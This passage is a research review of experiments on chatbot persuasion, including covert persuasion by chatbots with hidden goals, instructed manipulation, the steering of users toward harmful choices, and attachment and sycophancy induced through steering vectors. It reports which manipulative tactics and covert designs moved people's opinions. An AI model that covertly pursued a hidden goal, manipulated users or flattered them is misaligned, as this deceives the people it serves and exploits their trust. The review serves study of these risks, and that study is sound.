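Chen and colleagues also tested the prompt about facts and evidence, and got results that conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues'. The prompt made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. To see why, they had a language model rate the use of ten tactics in 4,790 conversations. People changed their minds more when the chatbot urged them to do something, such as ring their representative, and less when it rebutted what they had said. Named sources and numbers made no difference. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 unusually often urged people to act.

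This doesn't show that urging people to act persuades them. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the user has already been persuaded, and it has more to rebut when the user is resisting. The speed restriction in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is better evidence, because the researchers imposed it at random. But short messages leave less room for everything, including encouragement, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of facts either. It seems fairly safe to say that a persuader gains from fitting more into a conversation, but what it should include probably depends on the model.

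### Does tailoring the message help?

Early evidence suggested that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Matz and colleagues (2024) had a language model write messages to suit people's psychological profiles, and these persuaded people significantly better than untailored messages.

Later and larger experiments have mostly found much smaller effects. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 try to persuade about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on what schoolteachers may say about politics. Some read one general message, and some read one tailored to personal details and opinions they had given at the start of the survey. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or asked questions that might help them find their own reasons for changing their minds.

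Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The personal message did no better than the general one, and the questions often did worst. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points between approaches, so Argyle and colleagues could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

Tailoring messages to the individual probably does have a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to measure very small effects, and they tested three methods. They told the model what the person thought and why, trained a model on conversations that included such details, and used the details to help choose between draft replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

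The studies agree less on whether conversation is more persuasive than a static message. Argyle and colleagues found it no more persuasive than a single message, while Hackenburg and colleagues found it 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. One possible reason is that the conversations lasted a few minutes at most in the first study but averaged nine minutes in the second.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the results on tailoring differ partly because researchers mean different things by it. Some use a psychological profile, while others use a person's age, political party and opinion on immigration. Any chatbot can respond to what the user has just said, so these experiments measure only the additional effect of giving it information about the user in advance.

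Over six weeks of conversation, our lonely man has told a chatbot about the quarrel with his sister and revealed what he is ashamed of and which kinds of praise he responds to. Argyle and colleagues say that tailoring might work better with some piece of information that is hard to obtain. None of these experiments gave a model such personal details, so they are good evidence against the power of demographic targeting but only weak evidence about how much knowing someone well helps to persuade them.

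### Chatbots with instructions to manipulate

The experiments described above asked AI systems to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, and in some cases told it to manipulate people. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave an opinion or made a choice. In the policy studies they rated a proposal, in the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum (about $1,000 in the US) between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then split them at random into three groups:

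- With *explicit steering*, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- With *non-explicit steering*, it had the same kind of goal but no instructions to use those tactics. Its prompt told it not to invent facts or deceive the participant.
- The control group didn't talk to an AI. They turned over cards with one-sided arguments for the same kind of goal.

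The clearest outcome is whether people who started on the other side ended up on the side that the chatbot or the cards favoured. These percentages follow from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published:

| Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, the odds of switching sides were about three times as high with either chatbot as with the cards, and in policy about twice as high. In health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards, and perhaps slightly worse.

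The effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, about 60% of people who had talked to a chatbot staked some of a small bonus on the investments they had chosen, compared with 52% in the card group. Chatbots also got more people to sign a petition (about 40%, compared with 34%). They made no clear difference to how many people gave money to a political cause or paid for a trial of a supplement.

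In the policy conversations, the share of replies with manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but the number of people who switched hardly changed. The instruction made little difference to switching in finance either, but in health it raised the share who switched from 41% to 55%.

The manipulative instructions may have made a difference in the health conversations because they made the chatbot livelier, rather than because people are especially easy to manipulate about their health. Participants found the health chatbot dull and repetitive, and they rated it as more knowledgeable when it had those instructions. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody can check whether the manipulative tactics caused the difference in health.

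Some tactics seem to work better than others. People were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model spoke ill of another group or cast doubt on their sources of information, and less likely to where it appealed to fear or guilt. This doesn't prove that appeals to fear backfire, since a model might try frightening people only when nothing else has worked. The counts of each tactic are also rough because another language model made them. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

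Indian participants also differed from British and American ones on nearly every measure. For instance, they were more likely to commit money in the health and policy studies, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons include people who only saw cards, so they may reflect how readily people in each country agree to things rather than how easily a chatbot sways them.

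The bigger problem is that none of the nine studies included a chatbot that argued openly for the same option. Without one, the studies can't separate the effect of hiding the goal from that of having a conversation. People who discuss two investment funds with a chatbot may understand them better than people who turn over six cards, and Akbulut and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the large effect in finance. Their studies therefore show that a chatbot with a hidden goal can change people's choices, but not that hiding the goal helped.

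### Steering people towards bad choices

A smaller trial compared manipulative chatbots with a helpful one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or feelings. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Harmful options could include choosing a product that didn't exist or was far more than the person needed, or responding to a conflict by blaming themselves.

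Participants discussed each decision with one of three chatbots. The first tried to help them. The second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

In decisions about money, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases after talking to the second chatbot and 60% after talking to the third. For the helpful chatbot, the paper gives 28% in its results but 36% in its summary, without explaining the difference. In decisions about feelings, the figures were 42% and 41% for the manipulative chatbots and 13% for the helpful one. The differences between the manipulative and helpful chatbots are large even if the 36% figure is the correct one.

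Giving the chatbot a list of techniques added almost nothing to its effect, much as the instruction to manipulate usually added little in Akbulut and colleagues' studies. The list may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. In written comments about the money decisions, 29% of people whose chatbot had the techniques mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had only a hidden aim. Participants weren't asked about motives, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. Most people in both groups still described their chatbot as helpful.

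Fewer people noticed anything in the decisions about feelings (about 8% and 10%). In those decisions, the chatbot with the techniques mostly used pleasant ones, such as making the person feel good. For companion chatbots, this is more worrying than the results about money, because their users expect warmth and so have little reason to be suspicious of it.

The trial had only about 39 people in each group, and they had nothing to lose by taking bad advice about an imaginary purchase. A person who would check the reviews before spending $200 may not bother when the money isn't real. The helpful chatbot also steered people toward the good option, so part of the gap comes from its good advice. In money decisions, people switched to the good option in 32% of cases after talking to the helpful chatbot, and in about 5% after talking to either of the others.

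However, Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress. This was right, but it may have excluded some of the people who are easiest to manipulate. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful choices about money.

### Paid attention and single meetings

In all these experiments, researchers recruited and paid the participants. Outside an experiment, a manipulator has to get the target's attention and keep it. It is uncertain how much this difference matters. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people stayed for an average of seven exchanges, though they could collect their fee after two. But they had already set aside time for a survey, and little else was competing for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long political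 discussion with an AI in ordinary life.

Participants also had little chance to check what they were told. Akbulut and colleagues didn't allow people to leave the browser window during the study, because some of the organisations in it were fictional. In real life, someone who suspects a claim is false can look it up, ask a friend or take time to think. Being able to check claims matters particularly with the most persuasive systems, since they made the most false claims.

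None of the experiments built up a relationship between one person and one system. Some participants took part more than once, but they came back to discuss a different subject or make a different decision. The experiments therefore don't show how trust could make sustained interaction dangerous, or how repeated conversations could protect people by helping them see through the chatbot. This means we can't estimate the effect of six weeks of evening conversations by multiplying the effect of one. The effects also fade, and in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* most of the AI's influence had gone after five to ten months.

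The human persuaders were strangers too, so no participant had to choose between advice from a chatbot and advice from a friend or relative. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that the AI may not have the same advantage over someone the target already knows and trusts, who can draw on that relationship. Salespeople and negotiators may also have skills that debaters lack.

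## Does covert persuasion build up over weeks of ordinary use?

Eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's opinions in the trial by Velez and colleagues, and the effect didn't clearly grow from week to week. The trial is the best evidence so far on persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, but it leaves unclear whether covert persuasion is weak in general or whether this chatbot had too few chances to persuade and made too little use of them.

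### How the trial worked

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 signed up for a chatbot the researchers had built. Like ChatGPT, it could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences, so that the new one had some information about them from the start.

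For four weeks, everyone used the ordinary chatbot for paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a politician's claim. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, the covert group (1,422 people) used a version with hidden instructions about universal basic income, while the control group (1,106) and the open-conversation group (632) kept the ordinary one. The open-conversation group had its open conversation only in the final survey.

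Users could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The hidden instructions told the chatbot to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, and to add one or two sentences opposing the user's view. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The software deleted some closing paragraphs that a second AI model had rated as forced.

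Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas. It also relates to everyday worries about work and money, so a chatbot should have more chances to bring it up than it would with gun policy or immigration.

### A tenth of the effect of one open conversation

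| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in the share of people on the chatbot's side about $1,500 a month for everyone | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 words | 212 words |
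| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect plausibly lies between zero and 0.069 SD, and even the top of that range is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The trial's two models shifted opinion much more in a separate test with 1,000 people, where a single conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other.

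Users also answered questions about basic income in seven weekly surveys. The difference between the covert group and everyone else stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. Each weekly figure had a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, which is small enough to detect a rise to anything like 0.36 SD but too large to reliably detect a slow rise to 0.034 SD.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

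Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to have a persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, point out that this leaves out whether people would receive the message without being paid. They draw on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, where a voter must receive the message first. The effect on a population therefore depends on how many people receive the message and how much it changes their minds.

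This distinction can change how chatbots compare with older methods. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign using 2025 models would cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. But they thought traditional campaigns could still reach many more people.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then put an economics story at the top of every user's daily news digest and added suggested conversations about money to the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. At the earlier pace, that would have taken another 11 weeks.

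The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Over eight weeks, people it was supposed to persuade to support basic income averaged 3.0 such conversations, and people it was supposed to persuade to oppose basic income averaged 1.8.

Many political subjects would have offered even fewer chances for covert persuasion. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting during one week in September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections.

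### Adjusting for the people who never met the subject

Since 40% of the covert group never met the subject, the average of 0.034 SD understates the effect on the rest. If the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never saw a mention, the whole effect must have come from the other 60%:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The assumption seems reasonable, although the instructions could have affected the chatbot's replies in ways that a search for mentions of basic income would miss. The result also applies to people who give a chatbot openings to talk about basic income, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than others.

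Velez and colleagues made a stricter version of this adjustment. The chatbot sometimes hedged or didn't argue for its assigned side, so they counted only people who had heard at least one argument for that side. The hidden instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

The shortage of openings explains only part of the weak result, because most people did receive the message and it did little to change their minds. If everyone who came across the subject had shifted their views as much as people did in the open conversation, the average shift for the covert group would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22 SD. The actual figure was less than a sixth of that.

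They didn't necessarily hear too few words. Those who encountered the subject did so in an average of 3.7 conversations, with a median of 54 words each. That comes to about 200 words, nearly as many as in the open conversation. The estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an average that a few heavy users pull up. Still, it suggests that an argument is much less persuasive when a chatbot spreads it over several weeks. A passing remark in a conversation about a mortgage gives the user little reason to think about basic income, and the chatbot never gets to answer their objections.

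More mentions didn't seem to increase the effect either. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the first four weeks to predict which users would give the chatbot the most openings for persuasion. The third of users with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. This is evidence against a build-up, though it is of little use for predicting what happens when someone hears the same message twenty or fifty times.

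### How quickly the effects fade

The comparison between the two kinds of persuasion is also a little unfair, because people answered the survey straight after the open conversation but sometimes weeks after the covert remarks. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among users who had given the chatbot a chance to make such a remark in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so in the previous week. Users who happened to talk about money just before the survey may differ from others, but we would expect this pattern if the effect of each remark soon faded.

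Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The trial therefore can't show how much of the open conversation's effect remained after four weeks.

An earlier test on the same platform shows how one effect faded. For about a week in July 2026, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. With half of them, the chatbot followed hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. With the rest, it gave both sides. The one-sided version shifted opinion by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

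Other researchers have found that the effects fade at different rates, from quickly to hardly at all. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot that played a typical Republican. They felt much warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of that increase had gone within a week.

| Experiment | What changed | Soon after the conversation | Later | Share left |
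|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 0.46 SD | 0.05 SD after one week | 11% |
| Velez and colleagues, July test | Views on social media | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD after three weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | Support for benefits for undocumented immigrants | 0.363 points out of five | 0.206 points after five weeks | 57% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Views on British policies | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months | 14% |

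In the last of these experiments, human persuaders' influence fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, fading at least as much as the AI's. The AI's success at raising money for charity had also disappeared four and a half months later, when participants made a new decision about donating.

Some smaller effects have lasted better. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that arguments told as stories still had an effect after seven weeks, when other arguments no longer did. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 47 people talked to a chatbot that encouraged them to judge certain acts less harshly. Their average rating of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 at a later follow-up. The sample was too small to rule out a fair amount of fading.

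It may also be easier to make people doubtful than to make them sure. In an experiment with 1,968 people, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with GPT-4 could reduce confidence in a political view for up to 21 days, but found no sign that they could increase it. Talking a person out of a plan might therefore be easier than turning them into a fanatic.

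A manipulator could make up for fading by repeating the conversation. Suppose a user has one persuasive conversation a week and each adds the same amount. At the fading rate Chen and colleagues found, about 11% of the accumulated effect would disappear each week. Just after the eighth conversation, the total would be about five and a half times the effect of one. If opinions instead faded as quickly as Democrats' warmth towards Republicans, the total would never get much above the effect of a single conversation.

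This calculation assumes that each conversation adds the same amount of persuasion. That is doubtful, because people may have heard the best arguments by the second week or thought of answers to them.

### Four weeks of arguing with the same model

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, since its participants discussed the same subject every week. The paper provides the conversations and survey answers of 770 Italian adults. Each had four weekly sessions with one model about climate change, anxiety over mathematics or health misinformation. A session lasted ten exchanges. Afterwards, people rated how strongly they still held their original arguments and how far the conversation had changed their views.

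The models in *Talk2AI* had no position to promote, so the weekly conversations were closer to debates than to a persuasion campaign. The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's first message, keep later replies to about 100 words and never let the user change the subject. The website also offered users ready-made challenges, such as asking whether the model was sure.

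In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found that people's conviction mostly stayed close to where it had started, and those who began firmly convinced rarely became much less so. Yet many said the conversations had changed their views to some extent. They may have accepted a few points without giving up their position, or they may have overstated how much they had learned.

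People who trusted language models more were more likely to say that their views had changed. That doesn't justify the claim in the paper's title that models can persuade only susceptible people. People who trust chatbots may just be more willing to say that a chatbot influenced them, and the study had no comparison group that went without the conversations. More than two-thirds of the 2,644 people who registered dropped out or had unusable data, and those who finished may have been unusually patient with chatbots. Velez and colleagues did find a larger covert effect among users who had trusted their chatbot from early on (0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

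People's readiness to believe a chatbot may build up over time, rather than any particular opinion. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed misinformation with an AI system over a month, and their rate of agreement with it rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. This may have been sensible, since the AI was helping them judge claims correctly. In a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) found that how competent and useful people thought a chatbot was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

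The eight-week trial didn't test what a manipulator could do with such trust. Its open conversation took place with a separate chatbot inside the survey, so no participant heard a full, forceful argument from the assistant they had used for three months.

### Is AI persuasion weak, or was this trial too gentle?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. People rarely have persuasive conversations in ordinary life, and a chatbot that started more of them would be easier to notice. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that because campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, there should be signs by now if AI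 were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments. Tadepalli finds none, though successful covert persuasion would leave few signs.

The trial also suggests that covert persuasion could lose a provider goodwill before it loses any business. Even with such restrained remarks, the covert group thought the chatbot was slightly more biased than the control group did, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). But they trusted it about as much as the other users did and sent about as many messages.

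This result warrants caution because the chatbot was very restrained. It was told to promote one policy in one or two sentences, and to give up if no opening came. The researchers hadn't trained it to persuade, and participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know that researchers are recording them. They also think that persuasion spread over many conversations is harder to detect than persuasion within a single conversation, which is what existing tests mostly look for.

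Velez and colleagues' result is fairly strong evidence about what would happen if a company tried to shift its users' politics without anyone noticing. The company would have the same shortage of opportunities to persuade, probably on subjects where people have firmer views. Covert persuasion could still matter in a very close election, but it would be a poor way to change any particular person's mind.

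The result is much weaker evidence about a campaign whose operator chooses the moment, topic and target. The lonely man talks about his sister most evenings, so a chatbot trying to keep them apart wouldn't have to wait for an opening or keep its remarks brief. In the July test, users were already discussing social media, so the chatbot could argue at length without revealing its aim. Its effect was about three times that of the covert remarks on people who encountered them. The important difference seems to be whether the user already wants to talk about the manipulator's topic.

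Such a campaign could also look for people who are unusually easy to influence, and we can't tell from the trial how many there are. An average shift of 0.034 SD could mean that everyone moved by a twentieth of a point on the five-point scale, or that 19 people in 20 didn't move and the other one moved by nearly a whole point.

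## Does attachment to a chatbot grow with use, and does it give the chatbot influence?

People can grow more attached to a chatbot over a few weeks of conversation, at least on some measures. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether attachment makes them easier to persuade. A few studies have measured something close to both attachment and persuasion, and their results are mixed.

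### Turning friendliness up and down

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study of 3,534 British adults. Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered another survey about a month later.

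Kirk and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot is relationship-seeking, meaning it invites a personal bond. It might joke, express feelings, claim personal experiences or take a keen interest in the user's life. Developers can request this behaviour in a system prompt, but users can often undo it by telling the chatbot to act more like a tool, so the researchers changed the model internally instead.

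A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They then had a computer search for one list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when the software added it at a particular layer:

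new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controlled the chatbot's warmth. A value of 0 left the model unchanged, 0.5 made it moderately warm, and 1 gave the warmest version in the trial, while −0.5 and −1 made it colder than usual. In a test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily friendlier as λ rose, and about equally coherent at every setting.

Each participant was randomly assigned one of the five versions, a topic (personal matters or British politics), and a chatbot that either did or did not receive summaries of earlier conversations.

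The vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting slightly colder than any in the trial to 89% at one slightly warmer. So some of the effects attributed to warmth may be due to the model agreeing with users more.

### Liking and wanting

At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. But the warm versions still produced more attachment:

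| Rating out of 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Wanting to bring it problems, and using its information or advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

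These differences would probably be smaller if the comparison were with an ordinary chatbot instead of a deliberately cold one.

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness separation distress. It rose by about two points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. They may have become more attached, or the question may have made them sadder because the loss was close.

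At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% did it. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, which suggests that the goodbyes were more than politeness. However, the warm versions of the chatbot didn't get clearly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones.

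Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by participants' ratings of the chatbot's appeal, and wanting by their separation distress. Over the month, both rose for 45% of participants, but for 23% wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm version of the chatbot rather than politics with a cold one.

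The 23% includes anyone whose ratings moved in those directions, even slightly, so it isn't the share of people who became dependent. The trial also paid people to come back, so it couldn't show who would have returned unpaid.

Still, the separation of liking and wanting matters for manipulation because a target's simplest defence is to leave. Someone who talks to a chatbot for fun will probably stop when it becomes tiresome, for instance by constantly criticising his sister, but someone who wants the conversations without much enjoying them may put up with more.

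Most effects on attachment peaked at the moderate warmth setting, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3 on their scale, not far below the setting that produced the most attachment.

People could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory made no measurable difference to how much they liked it or to their wellbeing. Memory did make them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (by 3 points) and AI as slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points). Remembering someone may therefore do little to win their affection, although a manipulator could still use what the system remembers.

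The month of conversation didn't make people feel better either. Warm versions improved their mood just after a chat, but this benefit shrank over time, and warmth had no measurable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who talked about personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than those who talked about politics.

### Other trials of several weeks

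Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. The three chatbots had the same instructions about tone, to separate agreement from friendliness. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

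Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than users of the neutral one, and the feeling grew faster, even though neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Over the study, the sycophantic chatbot's users felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral chatbot's users (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven), though they spent as much time with other people.

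This growth conflicts with the British trial, where participants' feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell fastest with the warm versions. The two trials used different models and topics, and half of the British participants were talking about politics. It isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results, but evidently not every aspect of attachment deepens with use.

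*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a 2025 trial in which Fang and colleagues had 981 people use different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness, according to *When the market asks no price*. This is a correlation, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

People who already have a companion chatbot may warm to a new one quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 such people talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. In the third week, they began to see it much as they saw their own companion. If that is typical, a manipulator might not need to copy a companion's personality to benefit from a user's habits. But these people had already chosen to use companions, so the result may not apply to anyone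 else.

Outside trials, attachment is clearest when a company changes the product. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when their AI companion gets a new personality.

### Is this really attachment?

Some psychologists think researchers have been too quick to use words like "attachment" and "addiction". Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, and concluded that the studies hadn't shown either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

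Strictly defined, attachment and addiction both mean more than heavy use. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. A person with an addiction loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or carries on despite real harm.

By this standard, the British trial shows rather little. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with one question, and asked whether people wanted to bring their problems to the chatbot. But they didn't test whether the chatbot made anyone feel secure enough to explore, and using it for a few minutes a day for a month was unlikely to reveal severe harm to someone's life. They think it may be better to worry about chatbots displacing healthier activities than to compare them with drugs.

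Some researchers also define addiction and attachment in ways that make them hard to separate. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, mentions a definition of AI addiction as excessive attachment together with difficulty stopping. Researchers who use that definition cannot count anyone as addicted without also counting them as attached.

The review of 12 studies isn't presented as exhaustive, and the detailed records of its original search were lost. It also included physical robots, from which we can learn little about a text chatbot. And failing to show attachment doesn't prove that there isn't any.

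Manipulation may not require a bond that meets the clinical definition. A weaker feeling, such as guilt or not wanting to seem rude, could be enough to affect a small decision. The main question is whether people with stronger feelings towards a chatbot are more likely to do what it suggests.

### Are attached users easier to persuade?

Attachment could plausibly give a chatbot influence. Human scammers often spend weeks winning someone's trust before they ask for money. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, suggests that an AI system might use its rapport with a person to persuade them more effectively. Gausen's team at the UK government's AI Security Institute worked on the British trial, but Gausen gives no figures for this effect.

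The trial did include a way to test the chatbots' influence. Each week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with their chatbot and, in another conversation, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left the results for a separate paper. They could show whether the warm versions were more persuasive and whether that advantage grew as separation distress rose.

Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of attachment from the effect of a warm manner. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research in which chatbots that seemed warm and competent were better at getting people to donate to charity. It also cites evidence that warmth makes people a little more likely to accept an AI's answer when they are unsure. A chatbot can sound warm in a first conversation, so neither effect requires a relationship. A cleaner experiment would have the same warm chatbot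 make the same argument to two randomly assigned groups, one that had talked to it for a month and one that was using it for the first time.

In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot every day about their relationships. They felt closer to it with each session and became more willing to act on its suggestions, as we'd expect if closeness increased influence. But they also came to see the chatbot as more competent and more useful, and either change could explain why they took its advice more seriously.

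The comparison between groups counts slightly against closeness as the explanation because, at least after the first session, people whose chatbot was instructed to personalise its replies felt about as close to it as everyone else but were less willing to take its advice. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. After the fifth session, the chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on choosing plausible ones. Personalisation didn't make people accept more of the impossible ideas. But it hadn't made them feel any closer to the chatbot either, so the result doesn't show whether feeling closer would make people accept more of them.

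In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were more inclined to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice than on the neutral one's. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, but the intention to act on the advice didn't. If the feeling had made people steadily easier to influence, the intention should probably have grown too. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the feeling grew only slightly and people may not have done what they said they intended to do.

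A chatbot can also have a lot of influence over people who have no relationship with it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), about 75% of people who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. Some of them may have overstated this, since 60% of people who had only discussed their hobbies said the same. But if most people follow a chatbot's advice after 20 minutes, attachment can't add very much in cases like these. It might matter more when the advice is bad or the person doesn't want to take it.

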